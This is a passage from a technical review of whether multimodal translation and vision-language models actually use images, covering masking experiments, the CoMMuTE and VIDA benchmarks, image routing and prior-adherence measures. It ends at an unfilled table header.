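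The models may detect that a random photograph is unrelated to the text and ignore it. A random photograph is also a weak test, because it seldom shows the other meaning of the ambiguous word. A picture of a beach, for example, gives a model no reason to translate "glasses" as tumblers rather than spectacles.

An estimate of how much the right image helps can also depend on whether the researcher removes the image or blacks it out. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports on seven vision-language models that answered questions about images. All seven fell almost to chance without an image, but most stayed well above chance with a black image, even though it also showed nothing of the scene.

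Using the right image can also make a model less accurate. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), vision-language models rated how concrete words are and how easily they call up a mental picture. Photographs that matched the words raised the ratings, which often made them more accurate for concrete words but less accurate for abstract ones. Shuffled photographs did not shift the ratings in a consistent direction, so the models were responding to what the matching photographs showed.

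### When swapping changes nothing

An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. *ImgMT* (2026) tests four current models on translating text that appears inside images, such as infographics. For three of them, the scores with the full image, with only the layer that contains the text, and with no image differed by at most 0.49 points on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters. The paper suggests that the text may be clear enough without the picture or that the models may not be using the picture reliably, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

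A third possibility is that the image changes some important words but the average score barely reflects it. Even on *VIDA*, where every sentence needs its image, a wrong image lowered Qwen3.5-27B's COMET score by only 1.8 points, while the share of items it resolved fell by 10.4 percentage points.

The English–Chinese data from Wang and colleagues includes the sentence "The dummies need to be cleaned." Without the image, Qwen3.5-9B translated "dummies" as mannequins. With the photograph, which showed babies' dummies, the model translated the word correctly, and the sentence's COMET score rose from 57.6 to 98.0. In a test set of 1,000 sentences, that correction would raise the average score by 0.04.

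Most corrections are worth less. The image added about 4 COMET points on average to the sentences that needed it. The 2016 Multi30K test set has 21 such sentences in 1,000, by Futeral and colleagues' count for French. If the image helped as much there, its whole contribution would be less than 0.1 points. (This is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from different languages and data.)

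Losses on some sentences also partly offset gains on others. Across all of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, the image raised COMET from 85.75 to 87.79. They calculated that a system using the image only for sentences where it raises COMET would score 88.93. The net gain of 2.04 points is therefore 3.18 points of gains minus 1.14 points of losses. Some of those losses reflect only changes of wording. For a caption about a baseball player sliding into home plate, both translations convey the scene, but the one made with the image scored 3.3 points lower.

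### Hiding the words

Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues wanted to know whether networks ignore images because they can't use them or because Multi30K's captions leave them nothing to do. They therefore removed information from the text, which is the purpose of source masking. Their main experiments translated English into French, with three kinds of gap. The caption "a lady in a blue dress singing" shows how each works:

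- **Colours:** "a lady in a [blank] dress singing". This affects about 3% of the words.
- **Head nouns:** "a [blank] in a blue [blank] singing". The blanks replace the main noun of each phrase that annotators had linked to something in the photograph, about 26% of the words.
- **Everything after the first k words:** with k = 4, "a lady in a [blank] [blank] [blank]".

The researchers trained a new set of networks for each way of blanking out words, so the training captions had the same kind of blanks as the test captions. To swap the images, they paired the test captions with the test photographs in reverse order.

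With complete captions, the text-only network scored 70.6 METEOR and the three multimodal designs scored 70.7 to 70.9, which is not a statistically significant difference. With the colours hidden, the text-only network scored 68.4 and the multimodal designs scored 68.8 to 69.0, which is a significant gain. The gain is small even though attention to the photograph raised colour accuracy by 12 percentage points, because colour words make up only 3.1% of the words and the improvement therefore affects about four words in a thousand. On the captions that contained a colour, the best design gained 1.6 METEOR points.

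Hiding the nouns made the photographs much more useful. In French, the best network gained 4.2 METEOR points over the text-only one and lost 9.7 when the photographs were swapped. The gain and loss were 2.7 and 6.5 in German, and 1.7 and 4.1 in Czech. The effects may be smaller in German and Czech because those languages have many word endings, which the networks handled poorly because they treated each form as a separate word.

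The photographs were still a poor substitute for the missing words. Hiding the nouns lowered the French text-only score from 75.9 to 50.5 (on a different test set from the one used for the colours). The best network with photographs scored 54.7, recovering about a sixth of that loss. When it was given the wrong photographs, its score fell 9.7 points to 45.0, which is 5.5 points below the text-only network. More than half of the drop was therefore harm done by the wrong photographs, and the rest was the loss of help from the right ones.

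The experiment with the first k words shows how the effect changes with the amount of text. The table gives METEOR scores for French, and every column except the text-only one uses the same attention design.

| Words visible | Matching images | Text-only | Images swapped at test time | Wrong images in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 39.6 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
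| 12 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The loss from swapping the image shrinks from 6.4 points with four words visible to 0.7 with complete captions. The average caption is 12 words long, so showing 12 words leaves little for the photograph to add. With no words visible, the text-only network receives only the caption's length and has to make up a caption. The multimodal network can describe the photograph, and it scores about 7 points higher.

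The networks that received wrong images throughout training and testing scored almost the same as the text-only networks. They had learned to ignore the photographs, which carried no information about the captions. Regularisation therefore cannot explain the gains on masked captions, although Wu and colleagues' noise test suggests that it explains those on complete captions. With four words visible, the attention network has the same extra parts whichever photographs it gets, but its score improves only with the right ones, so the gain of 3.7 points comes from what the pictures show.

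### Text that contradicts the photograph

A wrong word is a harder problem for a network than a missing one. Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott altered the captions in four ways and kept the correct photographs. From "Two people walking on the beach", for example, they made:

- "Four people walking on the beach" (number)
- "Two people walking on the grass" (noun)
- "The beach walking on two people" (noun phrases switched)
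- "Two people walking through the beach" (preposition)

They expected a system that uses its images well to correct for the error and translate the original caption, so they compared the output with the original reference. The table shows how much METEOR scores fell.

| System | Original captions | Number | Noun | Noun phrases switched | Preposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 51.5 | −14.6 | −10.4 | −10.5 | −6.3 |
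| First state | 51.5 | −14.0 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −5.7 |
| Multiplied target words | 52.1 | −14.8 | −11.2 | −11.2 | −5.8 |
| Attention to regions | 48.2 | −13.2 | −9.4 | −11.2 | −5.4 |

Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott conclude that the systems mainly translate the text, partly because altering the words lowered scores far more than using the wrong photographs, which lowered them by at most 2.0 points. That comparison is weak evidence because any competent translator would score worse on the altered captions. A faithful translation of "four people", for example, loses points against a reference that has two. Some alterations also produced bad English or words that weren't in the systems' training data. The altered captions were much less predictable than the originals when measured with GPT-2, a language model.

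The comparison with the text-only system is more informative, because the multimodal systems would have lost much less than the text-only one if the photographs had corrected the errors. The largest advantage was on altered numbers, where the attention system lost 1.4 points less than the text-only system. As a share of their scores, the losses were nearly equal, at 27% for the attention system and 28% for the text-only system.

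It's also debatable whether a translator should correct the text. The attention system accurately translated "A city paddles an inflatable canoe" as *Eine Stadt paddelt in einem aufblasbaren Kanu*, although the photograph clearly shows a man. Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott count this as a failure to use the image. A user who had written "city" by mistake might agree, but one captioning a surreal cartoon would not.

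The result is consistent with the experiments with blanks. When a word is blanked out, the rest of the sentence and the training data may favour one noun over another by only two or three to one. But the word "city" favours *Stadt* so heavily that a network could give the photograph considerable weight and still follow the text.

### Whether the results carry over to complete sentences

The success of networks trained on captions with blanks shows that a network can learn to take information from a photograph. It is much weaker evidence about networks trained on complete captions, because those are different networks. *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Visual Context* (Caglayan, Ive and colleagues, 2020) directly compares the two kinds of training.

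A simultaneous translation system starts writing before it has read the whole sentence, so the later words are missing at first without anyone hiding them. In one experiment, systems had to write their first French word after reading only one English word. For a caption that begins "a woman", they had to choose between *un* and *une* after reading only "a", though they had the photograph from the start. The table shows how often each system correctly chose *une*.

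| Use of the photograph | Trained on complete captions | Trained on partial captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Attention to a grid of regions | 10.7% | 49% |
| Detected objects, added in the encoder | 7.9% | 71% |
| Detected objects, attention in the decoder | 18.7% | 72% |

The text-only systems always wrote *un*, because 69.4% of the French training captions that begin with an indefinite article begin with the masculine one. Multimodal systems trained on partial captions learned to use the photograph to identify the missing noun. Those trained on complete captions seldom did, even though they had the same photographs and the same noun was missing at test time. Every system chose the correct article once it was given one more word.

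These figures cover only captions about women, so a system that wrote *une* every time would score 100%. Results for captions that begin "a man" would show how much of the improvement comes from using the photograph accurately. Still, the large difference between the two columns means that a test with blanks in the training data measures what a design can learn. To find out what an existing network does, a researcher has to test it without changing its training.

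Li, Lv and colleagues found a similar gap between masked and complete captions when they compared image encoders. They hid up to four nouns per caption, then trained and tested their networks on the masked captions. The table gives BLEU scores for English–German translation on the 2016 test set.

| System | Complete captions | Nouns hidden, matching images | Nouns hidden, mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
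| Text-only | 41.02 | 21.64 | n/a |
| Gated fusion, ResNet-50 | 41.96 | 21.74 | 20.79 |
| Attention, Vision Transformer | 41.93 | 27.29 | 15.80 |
| Attention, object detector | 42.23 | 23.94 | 18.88 |
| Attention, captioning network | 42.50 | 25.50 | 16.98 |

The systems with ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer differ by only 0.03 points on complete captions, but the Vision Transformer is 5.6 points ahead when nouns are hidden. It also loses 11.5 points when the images are swapped, compared with about 1 for ResNet-50. The captioning network has the best score on complete captions but not on masked ones. So a ranking on either kind of caption is a poor guide to the other, and the system that translates complete captions best may not be the one that can get the most from a photograph.

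Hiding words for people, such as "man", "woman" or "boy", gave a similar result. Not counting errors in word endings, the text-only network filled 64% of these gaps correctly in German, and the Vision Transformer with attention filled 79%. An image encoder trained from scratch on Multi30K did not help. With up to four nouns hidden, the network that used it scored 2 points below the text-only network, and swapping the images made no difference.

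These results qualify a claim by Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues, who argued that weak image features and poor ways of connecting them do not explain why networks ignore images. Their networks gained from ResNet-50 features when the text was incomplete, but gated fusion gained only 0.1 points from the same kind of features in Li, Lv and colleagues' experiment. The amount of missing text may also matter, since gated fusion gained 3.4 BLEU points from ResNet-50 features when Wu and colleagues blanked out about 45% of the text.

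All these experiments are also limited because a blank, unlike an ambiguous word, marks exactly where the text is insufficient. A network can learn to use the photograph whenever it meets a blank. But the word "glasses" looks like any other noun, so a network that has learned to fill blanks from photographs may still translate it as *lunettes* without using the picture.

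## Ambiguous sentences with two images

To test whether a system uses images when no text is missing, researchers need complete sentences that contain an ambiguous word but no marker pointing to it. Futeral and colleagues built such a test, CoMMuTE (Contrastive Multilingual Multimodal Translation Evaluation). Each of its 155 English sentences is written around a different ambiguous word and comes with two images and two translations. Each image fits only one of the translations.

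### How the test works

Futeral and colleagues took 29 sentences from an earlier test of ambiguity in text and wrote the rest. For each sentence they chose two images, each clearly showing one of its meanings, and native speakers translated the sentence in both meanings into French, German and Czech. The sentences don't have to be captions. One is "We'll have to get rid of that mole", with a picture of a mole on someone's skin and another of the animal. The French translations are *Il va falloir enlever ce grain de beauté* for the mole on the skin and *Il va falloir se débarrasser de cette taupe* for the animal.

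The system doesn't write anything. It receives the sentence and one image, and the researchers calculate how likely each of the two translations is according to the system. They measure this with perplexity, which for a translation of N words is

PPL(y) = [p(y₁ | x, v) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, v) · … · p(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, x, v)]^(−1/N)

A lower perplexity is better. A system that gave every word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. The exponent adjusts for length, because a longer translation's probability is the product of more numbers below 1. The system is correct if it gives the lower perplexity to the translation that fits the image.

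Both French translations of the mole sentence have eight words. The table shows an example of the test with invented probabilities, listed in the order of the words.

| Image | Translation | Word probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | *grain de beauté* | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.082 | 1.37 |
| Skin | *taupe* | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.010 | 1.77 |
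| Animal | *grain de beauté* | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.005 | 1.93 |
| Animal | *taupe* | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.104 | 1.33 |

This system gives the correct translation the lower perplexity both times. With the picture of skin, *grain de beauté* has a perplexity of 1.37 and *taupe* 1.77. With the picture of the animal, *taupe* has 1.33 and *grain de beauté* 1.93. The 155 sentences give 310 such comparisons, and disambiguation accuracy is the share that the system gets right.

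### Why a text-only system scores exactly 50%

A text-only system receives no image, so each translation's perplexity is the same whichever image accompanies the sentence. Suppose the perplexity is 1.72 for the translation with *grain de beauté* and 1.45 for the one with *taupe*. The system then selects *taupe* for both images, which is right for the animal and wrong for the skin mark. It gets one of the two images right for every sentence, so its accuracy is exactly 50%, barring ties.

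Knowing which meaning is more frequent doesn't help a model when each sentence comes with one image for each meaning. If "mole" meant the animal in 99 of 100 training sentences, always translating it as *taupe* would still be right for one image and wrong for the other. Goyal and colleagues used the same principle when they paired each question about an image with a second image that needed a different answer.

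For each sentence there are three possible outcomes. Let b be the share of sentences for which a system is right with both images, s the share for which it prefers the same translation both times, and w the share for which it is wrong with both. Then

accuracy = b + s/2, and since b + s + w = 1, 2 · accuracy − 1 = b − w

A text-only system makes the same choice for both images every time, so s = 1. If a system never matches both images to the wrong translations (w = 0), an accuracy of 60% means that it changes its choice to fit the image for only 20% of the sentences.

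The 50% ceiling applies only if the text is the same for both images. *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) reports 64.0% in German for a text-only translation model that also received a written description of each image.

### Systems that score at chance

Futeral and colleagues retrained several published multimodal systems and tested them on CoMMuTE. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

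| System | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text-only system | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gated fusion | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| Graph-MMT | 50.2% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| VTLM + MMT | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Gated fusion was trained only on Multi30K, as was Graph-MMT, a 2020 system that links words to matching regions of the image. VTLM + MMT was first pretrained on a much larger set of captioned images, but the pretraining didn't help either.

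A gated-fusion network with a completely closed gate would score exactly 50% in every run. The German and Czech averages differ slightly from this, so the images must have changed a few choices, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

Multi30K scores don't show whether a model uses its images. On the 2016 French test set, Futeral and colleagues' best text-only system and their multimodal system, VGAMT, both scored 67.2 BLEU. On CoMMuTE, the text-only system scores 50% by design, while VGAMT, which they trained to depend on its images, scored 67.1%.

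Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2024) give evidence in *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation* that unclear images do not explain scores at chance. They had professional translators extend CoMMuTE to Arabic, Russian and Chinese, then tested NLLB-SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text in any of the benchmark's six target languages matches an image. It was right in 75.0% of cases in French, 75.8% in Russian, 76.0% in Czech, 82.6% in Arabic, 83.7% in German and 88.1% in Chinese. Most of the images therefore contain the answer in a form that an existing image encoder can extract.

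They call these figures an approximate upper bound for translation systems with the same image features, but the comparison isn't quite fair because NLLB-SigLIP doesn't translate. It is given a translation and two images, and it counts as right if the matching image is more similar to the translation. A translation system has to compare two translations for one image, which is harder if it strongly favors one of them from the text alone. Such a preference can't affect NLLB-SigLIP's result, because it compares both images with the same text.

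### When the image changes the probabilities but not the choice

One CoMMuTE sentence is "The beam seems to be moving". French uses *rayon* for a beam of light and *poutre* for a beam that supports a roof. With a picture of a beam of light, VGAMT gave the *rayon* translation a perplexity of 1.85 and the *poutre* translation 1.41, so it rated the wrong translation as more likely. When Futeral and colleagues replaced the picture with one of a roof beam, the perplexity of the *rayon* translation rose to 2.62. The picture of light had therefore made the right translation more likely, but not enough to outrank the wrong one.

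*Assessing the Role of Imagery in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2024) introduces scores that detect such cases. Its image score keeps the translation fixed and swaps the image. The system counts as right if the translation has a lower perplexity with the matching image than with the other one. This resembles the probability version of Elliott's image-awareness test, except that the wrong image shows the word's other meaning and each case is scored only as right or wrong, regardless of the size of the difference.

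They also introduced a stricter joint version of each score. The joint translation score counts a sentence only if the system picks the right translation for both images. The joint image score counts it only if each translation becomes more likely with its own image. A text-only system gets 0% on the joint translation score because it makes the same choice for both images.

They tested English–French systems on 154 of the sentences. The version of VGAMT they tested was simplified and used only one kind of image feature. CLIP-Trans was trained to caption images and then to translate text, but never to translate with images.

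| System | Right translation for an image | For both images | Right image for a translation | For both translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAMT | 63% | 26% | 81% | 66% |
| CLIP-Trans | 51% | 3% | 58% | 22% |
| Gated fusion | 50% | 2% | 51% | 11% |
| Gated fusion, gate fixed at 0.25 | 52% | 10% | 51% | 12% |

By the formula above, VGAMT ranked the same translation higher for both images in about 74% of the sentences. Yet in 66% of the sentences, each image made its own translation more likely. VGAMT's 81% is higher than the 75.0% that NLLB-SigLIP reached in French on the same kind of comparison, although the two models use different image features. So failure to recognise what the images show isn't VGAMT's main weakness on this test.

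To see what the images changed, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues compared VGAMT's choices when given the real images with its choices when given a blend of the two pictures at half strength each. They used the blend because removing the image would have given the system an input unlike anything in its training. With the real images instead of the blend, 13% of the choices changed from wrong to right, none changed from right to wrong, and another 37% stayed wrong.

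They also collected four more images for each meaning, giving 25 pairs per sentence, and looked for the best and worst pair for each system. With the best pairs, VGAMT's joint image score rose to 92%. This overstates its performance because they picked the pairs after seeing the results, and the same selection raised gated fusion from 11% to 48%. The worst pairs are more informative. VGAMT still scored 33% with them, so all 25 pairs changed both probabilities in the right direction for a third of the sentences, while gated fusion had no such sentences.

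Even with the best pairs, VGAMT translated only 34% of the sentences correctly for both images. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues conclude that the preference from the text is too strong for the image to overturn. This result would be expected if the network underweights visual evidence.

They checked two other explanations. Averaging over all the words might hide the few that matter, so they left out the opening words that the two translations share, but the scores fell slightly. The system's probabilities might also be generally too extreme or too even, but rescaling them made no difference.

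A third possible explanation is that the wording of the translations may account for part of the apparent preference for one meaning. The two French translations of the mole sentence use different verbs (*enlever* and *se débarrasser de*) as well as different nouns. A system that assigns a much higher probability to one verb will tend to score that translation higher for both images, even if it has no strong bias toward either meaning of "mole". Using pairs of translations that differ only in the ambiguous word, as far as grammar allows, would separate the effect of meaning from that of wording.

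The conclusion also rests mainly on one system, since CLIP-Trans shows only a weak effect and gated fusion shows none. With gated fusion, one of the two images made both translations more likely in about 80% of the sentences, so the image's effect on the probabilities had little to do with its meaning. Fixing the gate at 0.25 let more image information through and changed more choices, but the image score stayed at 51%. In systems like this, the problem starts earlier, because the network hasn't learned to connect the image with the right words.

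### Earlier sets of ambiguous sentences

Most sets of ambiguous sentences collected before CoMMuTE pair each sentence with a single image. A text-only system can then score well by always choosing the most frequent meaning, and often the sentence alone is enough to tell which meaning is correct.

Ambiguous COCO shows how the second problem arises. According to *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation*, the organisers began with VerSe, a dataset that labels photographs with the sense of a verb such as "play". They kept the verbs that occurred in more than one sense, found captions containing them, and aimed for one to three captions per sense. This ensured variety, but the labels describe what the verb means in the photograph, and the organisers didn't check whether a reader could tell that meaning from the caption alone. People describing a photograph usually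 mention the objects involved, as in "passing another vehicle".

Scores on Ambiguous COCO can't show whether a system uses images. For French, Futeral and colleagues' text-only system scored 51.5 BLEU and their multimodal system, VGAMT, scored 51.1, even though VGAMT does use images on CoMMuTE.

Wang and colleagues describe Multimodal Lexical Translation, a dataset from 2018, as a collection of ambiguous words with their translations, each in the context of a sentence and an image. Futeral and colleagues found that the sentence was generally enough to translate these words correctly. A later dataset, 3AM, has 26,000 English–Chinese pairs that its creators selected because they contain ambiguous words. Wang and colleagues note that neither dataset records whether the rest of the sentence resolves the ambiguity.

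The captions in AmbigCaps often don't clearly indicate gender, yet the text-only network chose the right pronouns 73.9% of the time. Futeral and colleagues argue that text-only systems can also guess correctly on the earlier sets, because one meaning is often more common or fits the surrounding words better. It is hard to measure how much a text-only system gains from this, so a multimodal score on such a set means little without a text-only score. On CoMMuTE, the text-only score is 50% in every language.

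### Limits of the test

CoMMuTE is so small that each sentence accounts for 0.65 percentage points of a system's score. The error margins that researchers usually report cover only differences between training runs, not the choice of sentences. Judging by how much VGAMT's results vary between sentences, a different set of 154 similar sentences could have changed its 63% score by about 3.5 points in either direction. A system's two-point lead over another is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless a sentence-by-sentence comparison shows a consistent difference.

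The researchers chose the ambiguities and looked for images that show each meaning clearly. The sentences average 6.5 words, about half the length of a Multi30K caption, so they contain few other clues to the intended meaning. The sentences cover words with two distinct meanings but not other kinds of ambiguity, such as the gender of a doctor when only the image shows it.

CoMMuTE counts both meanings equally, however rare one is. In the earlier example, a system that always writes *lunettes* is right for nine photographs out of ten, but it would score 50% on an item about glasses. CoMMuTE accuracy measures how well a system uses images, but it can't be used to predict how often users will see a wrong word.

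CoMMuTE contains only ambiguous sentences, so it can't show whether images interfere with a system's translation when the text is already clear. Futeral and colleagues still use Multi30K to check for that.

Ranking two translations is easier than writing one. Multilingual OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, chose the right Czech translation in 59.1% of the comparisons, more than most of the translation systems in the 2024 paper. But when it translated Multi30K captions into Czech, it scored 3.3 BLEU, compared with 26.6 for a small text-only system.

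A system's own translation may match neither of the two candidates it ranks. For a sentence about passing someone a bow, the CoMMuTE images show a ribbon and an archer's bow. Futeral and colleagues' text-only system wrote *noeud papillon*, a bow tie, for both. The ranking test still counts the system as correct for one of the two images, although its own translation is wrong for both.

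## Whether large vision-language models still translate from text habits

A vision-language model writes its own translation, so a test can check whether the ambiguous words in that translation fit the image, instead of asking the model to rank two finished sentences. *VIDA*, an English–Chinese test set from May 2026, does this. On it, Qwen3.5-27B resolved 46.5% of the items with the right image and 38.1% with no image. The images clearly helped, but the model still failed on more than half of the items even with the right image. How many of those failures come from text habits depends partly on how the researchers chose and scored the items.

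### Choosing and scoring the items

The researchers began with 26,452 English sentences, each paired with an image, from two existing collections. GPT-4o removed pairs whose image did not match the text, leaving 14,993. Two language models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, read each sentence without its image, and the researchers kept only the 2,500 that both models judged ambiguous. GPT-4o was given the images and translated these sentences. Two native Chinese speakers checked every translation and rewrote any that missed the intended meaning or read badly.

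A sentence counts as ambiguous if it has more than one possible reading, even if one of them is much more likely. That is why a model can resolve 38.1% of the items without seeing anything. The items fall into three groups:

- **Word-level** (1,932 items, 580 of them for testing): mostly words or phrases with several meanings.
- **Sentence-level** (312 items, all for testing): sentences such as one in which a woman has "got a green thumb", which could describe her gardening or the colour of her thumb.
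- **Collective nouns** (256 items, all for testing): vague nouns such as "object", which the reference translation replaces with the thing in the picture. In one item this is a paddle.

To score the translations, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on about 3,000 translations, half of which conveyed the intended meaning. For each ambiguous phrase, this judge receives the English sentence, the system's translation, a reference translation and the intended meaning, and labels the translation "correct" or "incorrect". On 500 items, its labels agreed closely with those of human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A second judge, built on a Llama model, scored one system at 47.7%, compared with 46.1% from the first, so errors by the judge probably explain little of the low scores.

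The scoring is strict, though, because an item passes only if the model resolves every ambiguous phrase in it correctly, and word-level items have 1.8 such phrases on average. Qwen3.5-27B resolved 57.3% of individual phrases correctly. The table shows the share of items in which the two strongest models resolved every phrase.

| Group | Test items | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
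| Word-level | 580 | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Sentence-level | 312 | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Collective nouns | 256 | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| All | 1,148 | 46.5% | 44.5% |

The collective nouns lower the totals, and they are the weakest evidence of a text habit. The Chinese word 物体 is a faithful translation of "object", but the judge counts it as wrong if the picture shows a paddle. A model could recognise the paddle and still write 物体 because the caption uses "object". Many human translators would do the same unless told to be more specific. Without the collective nouns, Qwen3.5-27B resolves 56% of the items and Gemma-4-26B-A4B resolves 53%.

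The image also helped Qwen3.5-27B much more with sentences than with single words. Removing it lowered the model's score on the sentence-level items from 57.1% to 35.6%, a loss of 67 items. The loss over the whole test set was 96 items, so the other two groups together lost only about 29 of their 836. For single words, the model did almost as well from the text alone. It still failed on 44% of the word-level items even with the image, so it probably had more to gain from the pictures and made poor use of them.

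### Fine-tuning on written reasoning

The researchers also tested whether models resolve more ambiguities after training that spells out how to use the image. They fine-tuned each model in two ways on the 1,352 word-level items set aside for training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to write the reference translation directly. In the other method, it learns to write out its reasoning first, in six steps. It describes the parts of the image that correspond to key words, drafts a translation, marks any words that are still ambiguous, looks at the image again for those words, changes only them, and checks the result. The researchers produced these reasoning texts from a fixed template.

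The table shows the share of items resolved by three open models from 2025.

| Model | Group | No fine-tuning | Ordinary | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Word-level | 46.4% | 49.3% | 46.9% |
| | Sentence-level | 51.3% | 52.6% | 60.3% |
| | Collective nouns | 12.2% | 14.5% | 27.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | Word-level | 46.6% | 50.2% | 51.4% |
| | Sentence-level | 50.0% | 55.5% | 59.0% |
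| | Collective nouns | 12.2% | 14.9% | 32.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | Word-level | 47.6% | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| | Sentence-level | 47.4% | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| | Collective nouns | 12.2% | 12.9% | 32.9% |

For the two smaller models, *VIDA* reports exact McNemar tests on the groups that were not in the training data. A McNemar test ignores items on which both versions succeed or both fail, and measures whether the remaining items favour one version more than chance would explain. On collective nouns, reasoning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17.6 for InternVL3-8B (p < 0.00001 for both). On sentence-level items, the 7.7-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is significant (p = 0.0012), but the 3.5-point gain for InternVL3-8B is not (p = 0.135). The three significant results remain significant after correction for four comparisons.

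On the word-level items, the kind the models trained on, reasoning made no clear difference. The reasoning version of InternVL3-8B succeeded on 71 items that the ordinary version failed, and the reverse happened on 64. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the counts were 48 and 62. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The large gain on collective nouns may come simply from the template, which trains a model to find underspecified words and replace them with what the image shows. The collective-noun items test exactly that. A model could learn this habit without getting any better at choosing between two senses of a word. This also explains how the fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, at 48.8% overall, beat Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model more than three times its size. Its lead comes almost entirely from the collective nouns, and it is 4.4 points behind on word-level items. A fairer comparison would prompt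 Qwen3.5-27B to name vague objects specifically. Swapping the images for the fine-tuned models would also help, since the published swaps cover the models only before fine-tuning.

Writing out the reasoning also made some translations worse. The ordinary version succeeded and the reasoning version failed on 126 word-level items. In 109 of them, the model first reached the right interpretation and then abandoned it. It misread the image in only 4. One caption compares something to an "iPod's touch", meaning its touch screen. The model initially interpreted the phrase correctly, but then connected it with someone physically touching a device and changed a good translation into a bad one.

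### Deciding from the text whether to send the image

Images may help current models with lexical ambiguity more than the word-level results on *VIDA* suggest. Wang and colleagues, who selected their sentences differently, found a much larger benefit. With Qwen3.5-9B, the image raised COMET from 82.8 to 86.9 on the sentences they had labelled as needing it. The gain was about 0.3 or less on sentences without ambiguity and on those whose own words resolve it.

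To assign the labels, the researchers had one language model list the phrases in each sentence that could have several Chinese translations, and two others judge whether the rest of the sentence settled the meaning. If it didn't, they used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to compare the image with each possible reading. They applied the label "vision needed" automatically if one reading fitted clearly better than the others, reviewed close cases by hand, and discarded the item if no reading fitted well. Two people then screened the 3,300 remaining candidates and removed 247.

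The SigLIP step probably explains part of the contrast with *VIDA*, even though the two datasets share some sentences. It favours pictures that a model can easily match to one meaning, so a translation model that uses the picture at all has a good chance of finding the right meaning. The two measures also differ, and a COMET score of 86.9 doesn't show how many ambiguities the model resolved.

Other open models gained similar amounts on the sentences that needed images. InternVL3.5-8B gained 4.5 COMET points and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B gained 3.9. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, gained only 2.0, and it lost 2.9 points on unambiguous sentences when it received their images, a loss the newer models largely avoid.

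Since most sentences gain nothing from the image, Wang and colleagues built PreVIR, a router that decides whether to send it to the translation model. The router, a small language model called XLM-RoBERTa, uses only the English sentence to estimate the probability that the text leaves a translation choice open. If the probability is at least 0.5, the translation model receives the image; otherwise, it translates the text alone, and the system doesn't have to process the image.

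On 344 test sentences, the router sent the image for 85% of the sentences that needed it and for 11.5% of those whose text resolved the ambiguity. Overall, it used 46% of the images. The COMET score was 87.5 with routing, 87.8 when the model always received the image, and 85.7 when it never did. The 0.3-point loss from routing is not statistically significant. With the researchers' labels instead of the router's predictions, the score would have been 87.7, so the router's mistakes lowered the score only slightly on average.

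Withholding the image can still ruin the translation of individual sentences. The router correctly sent the image for the sentence about babies' dummies, but it wrongly withheld the one for "I know – good job there are showers". That sentence was about rain, but without the image Qwen3.5-9B translated "showers" as 淋浴间 (shower cubicles). With the image, it correctly wrote 阵雨 (rain showers), and the sentence's COMET score rose from 55.4 to 86.1.

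Qwen3.5-9B has a language prior in both cases, since it produces a wrong meaning when it receives only text. But it isn't taking a shortcut, because it drops that meaning when it also receives the image. The router caused the mistake about the showers.

### When a wrong answer is a text habit

A failed item on *VIDA* could come from a text habit, a misread picture, a faithful translation of a vague word, or a change of answer during reasoning. Telling these apart requires at least the same model's translation of that item without the image. If the same wrong word appears both times, the model has probably fallen back on the text. If the words differ, the image changed the choice, but not to the right word. The published results give the number of items resolved under each condition but not how often a wrong translation stays the same when the image is removed.

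*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for questions about pictures. Its benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about unusual but real or possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. One picture shows a sum to which a boy has handwritten the answer 110 instead of the correct 114. Most of the models answered 114 when asked what he had written.

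Each model answers every question twice, first without the picture and then with it. The researchers drop any question that the model gets right without the picture, because a repeated answer would then be correct. Among the remaining questions, the prior adherence rate is the share for which the model gives its earlier, wrong answer again:

prior adherence = (wrong answers repeated with the picture) / (questions answered wrongly without it)

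Measuring each model against its own earlier answers matters because different models can give different answers without a picture. Ma and colleagues found that agreement between models on such answers was below 80%. They also found that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks of this kind without a picture.

The table shows three closed models and one open one.

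| Model | Correct with the picture | Repeats its wrong answer | Gives another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
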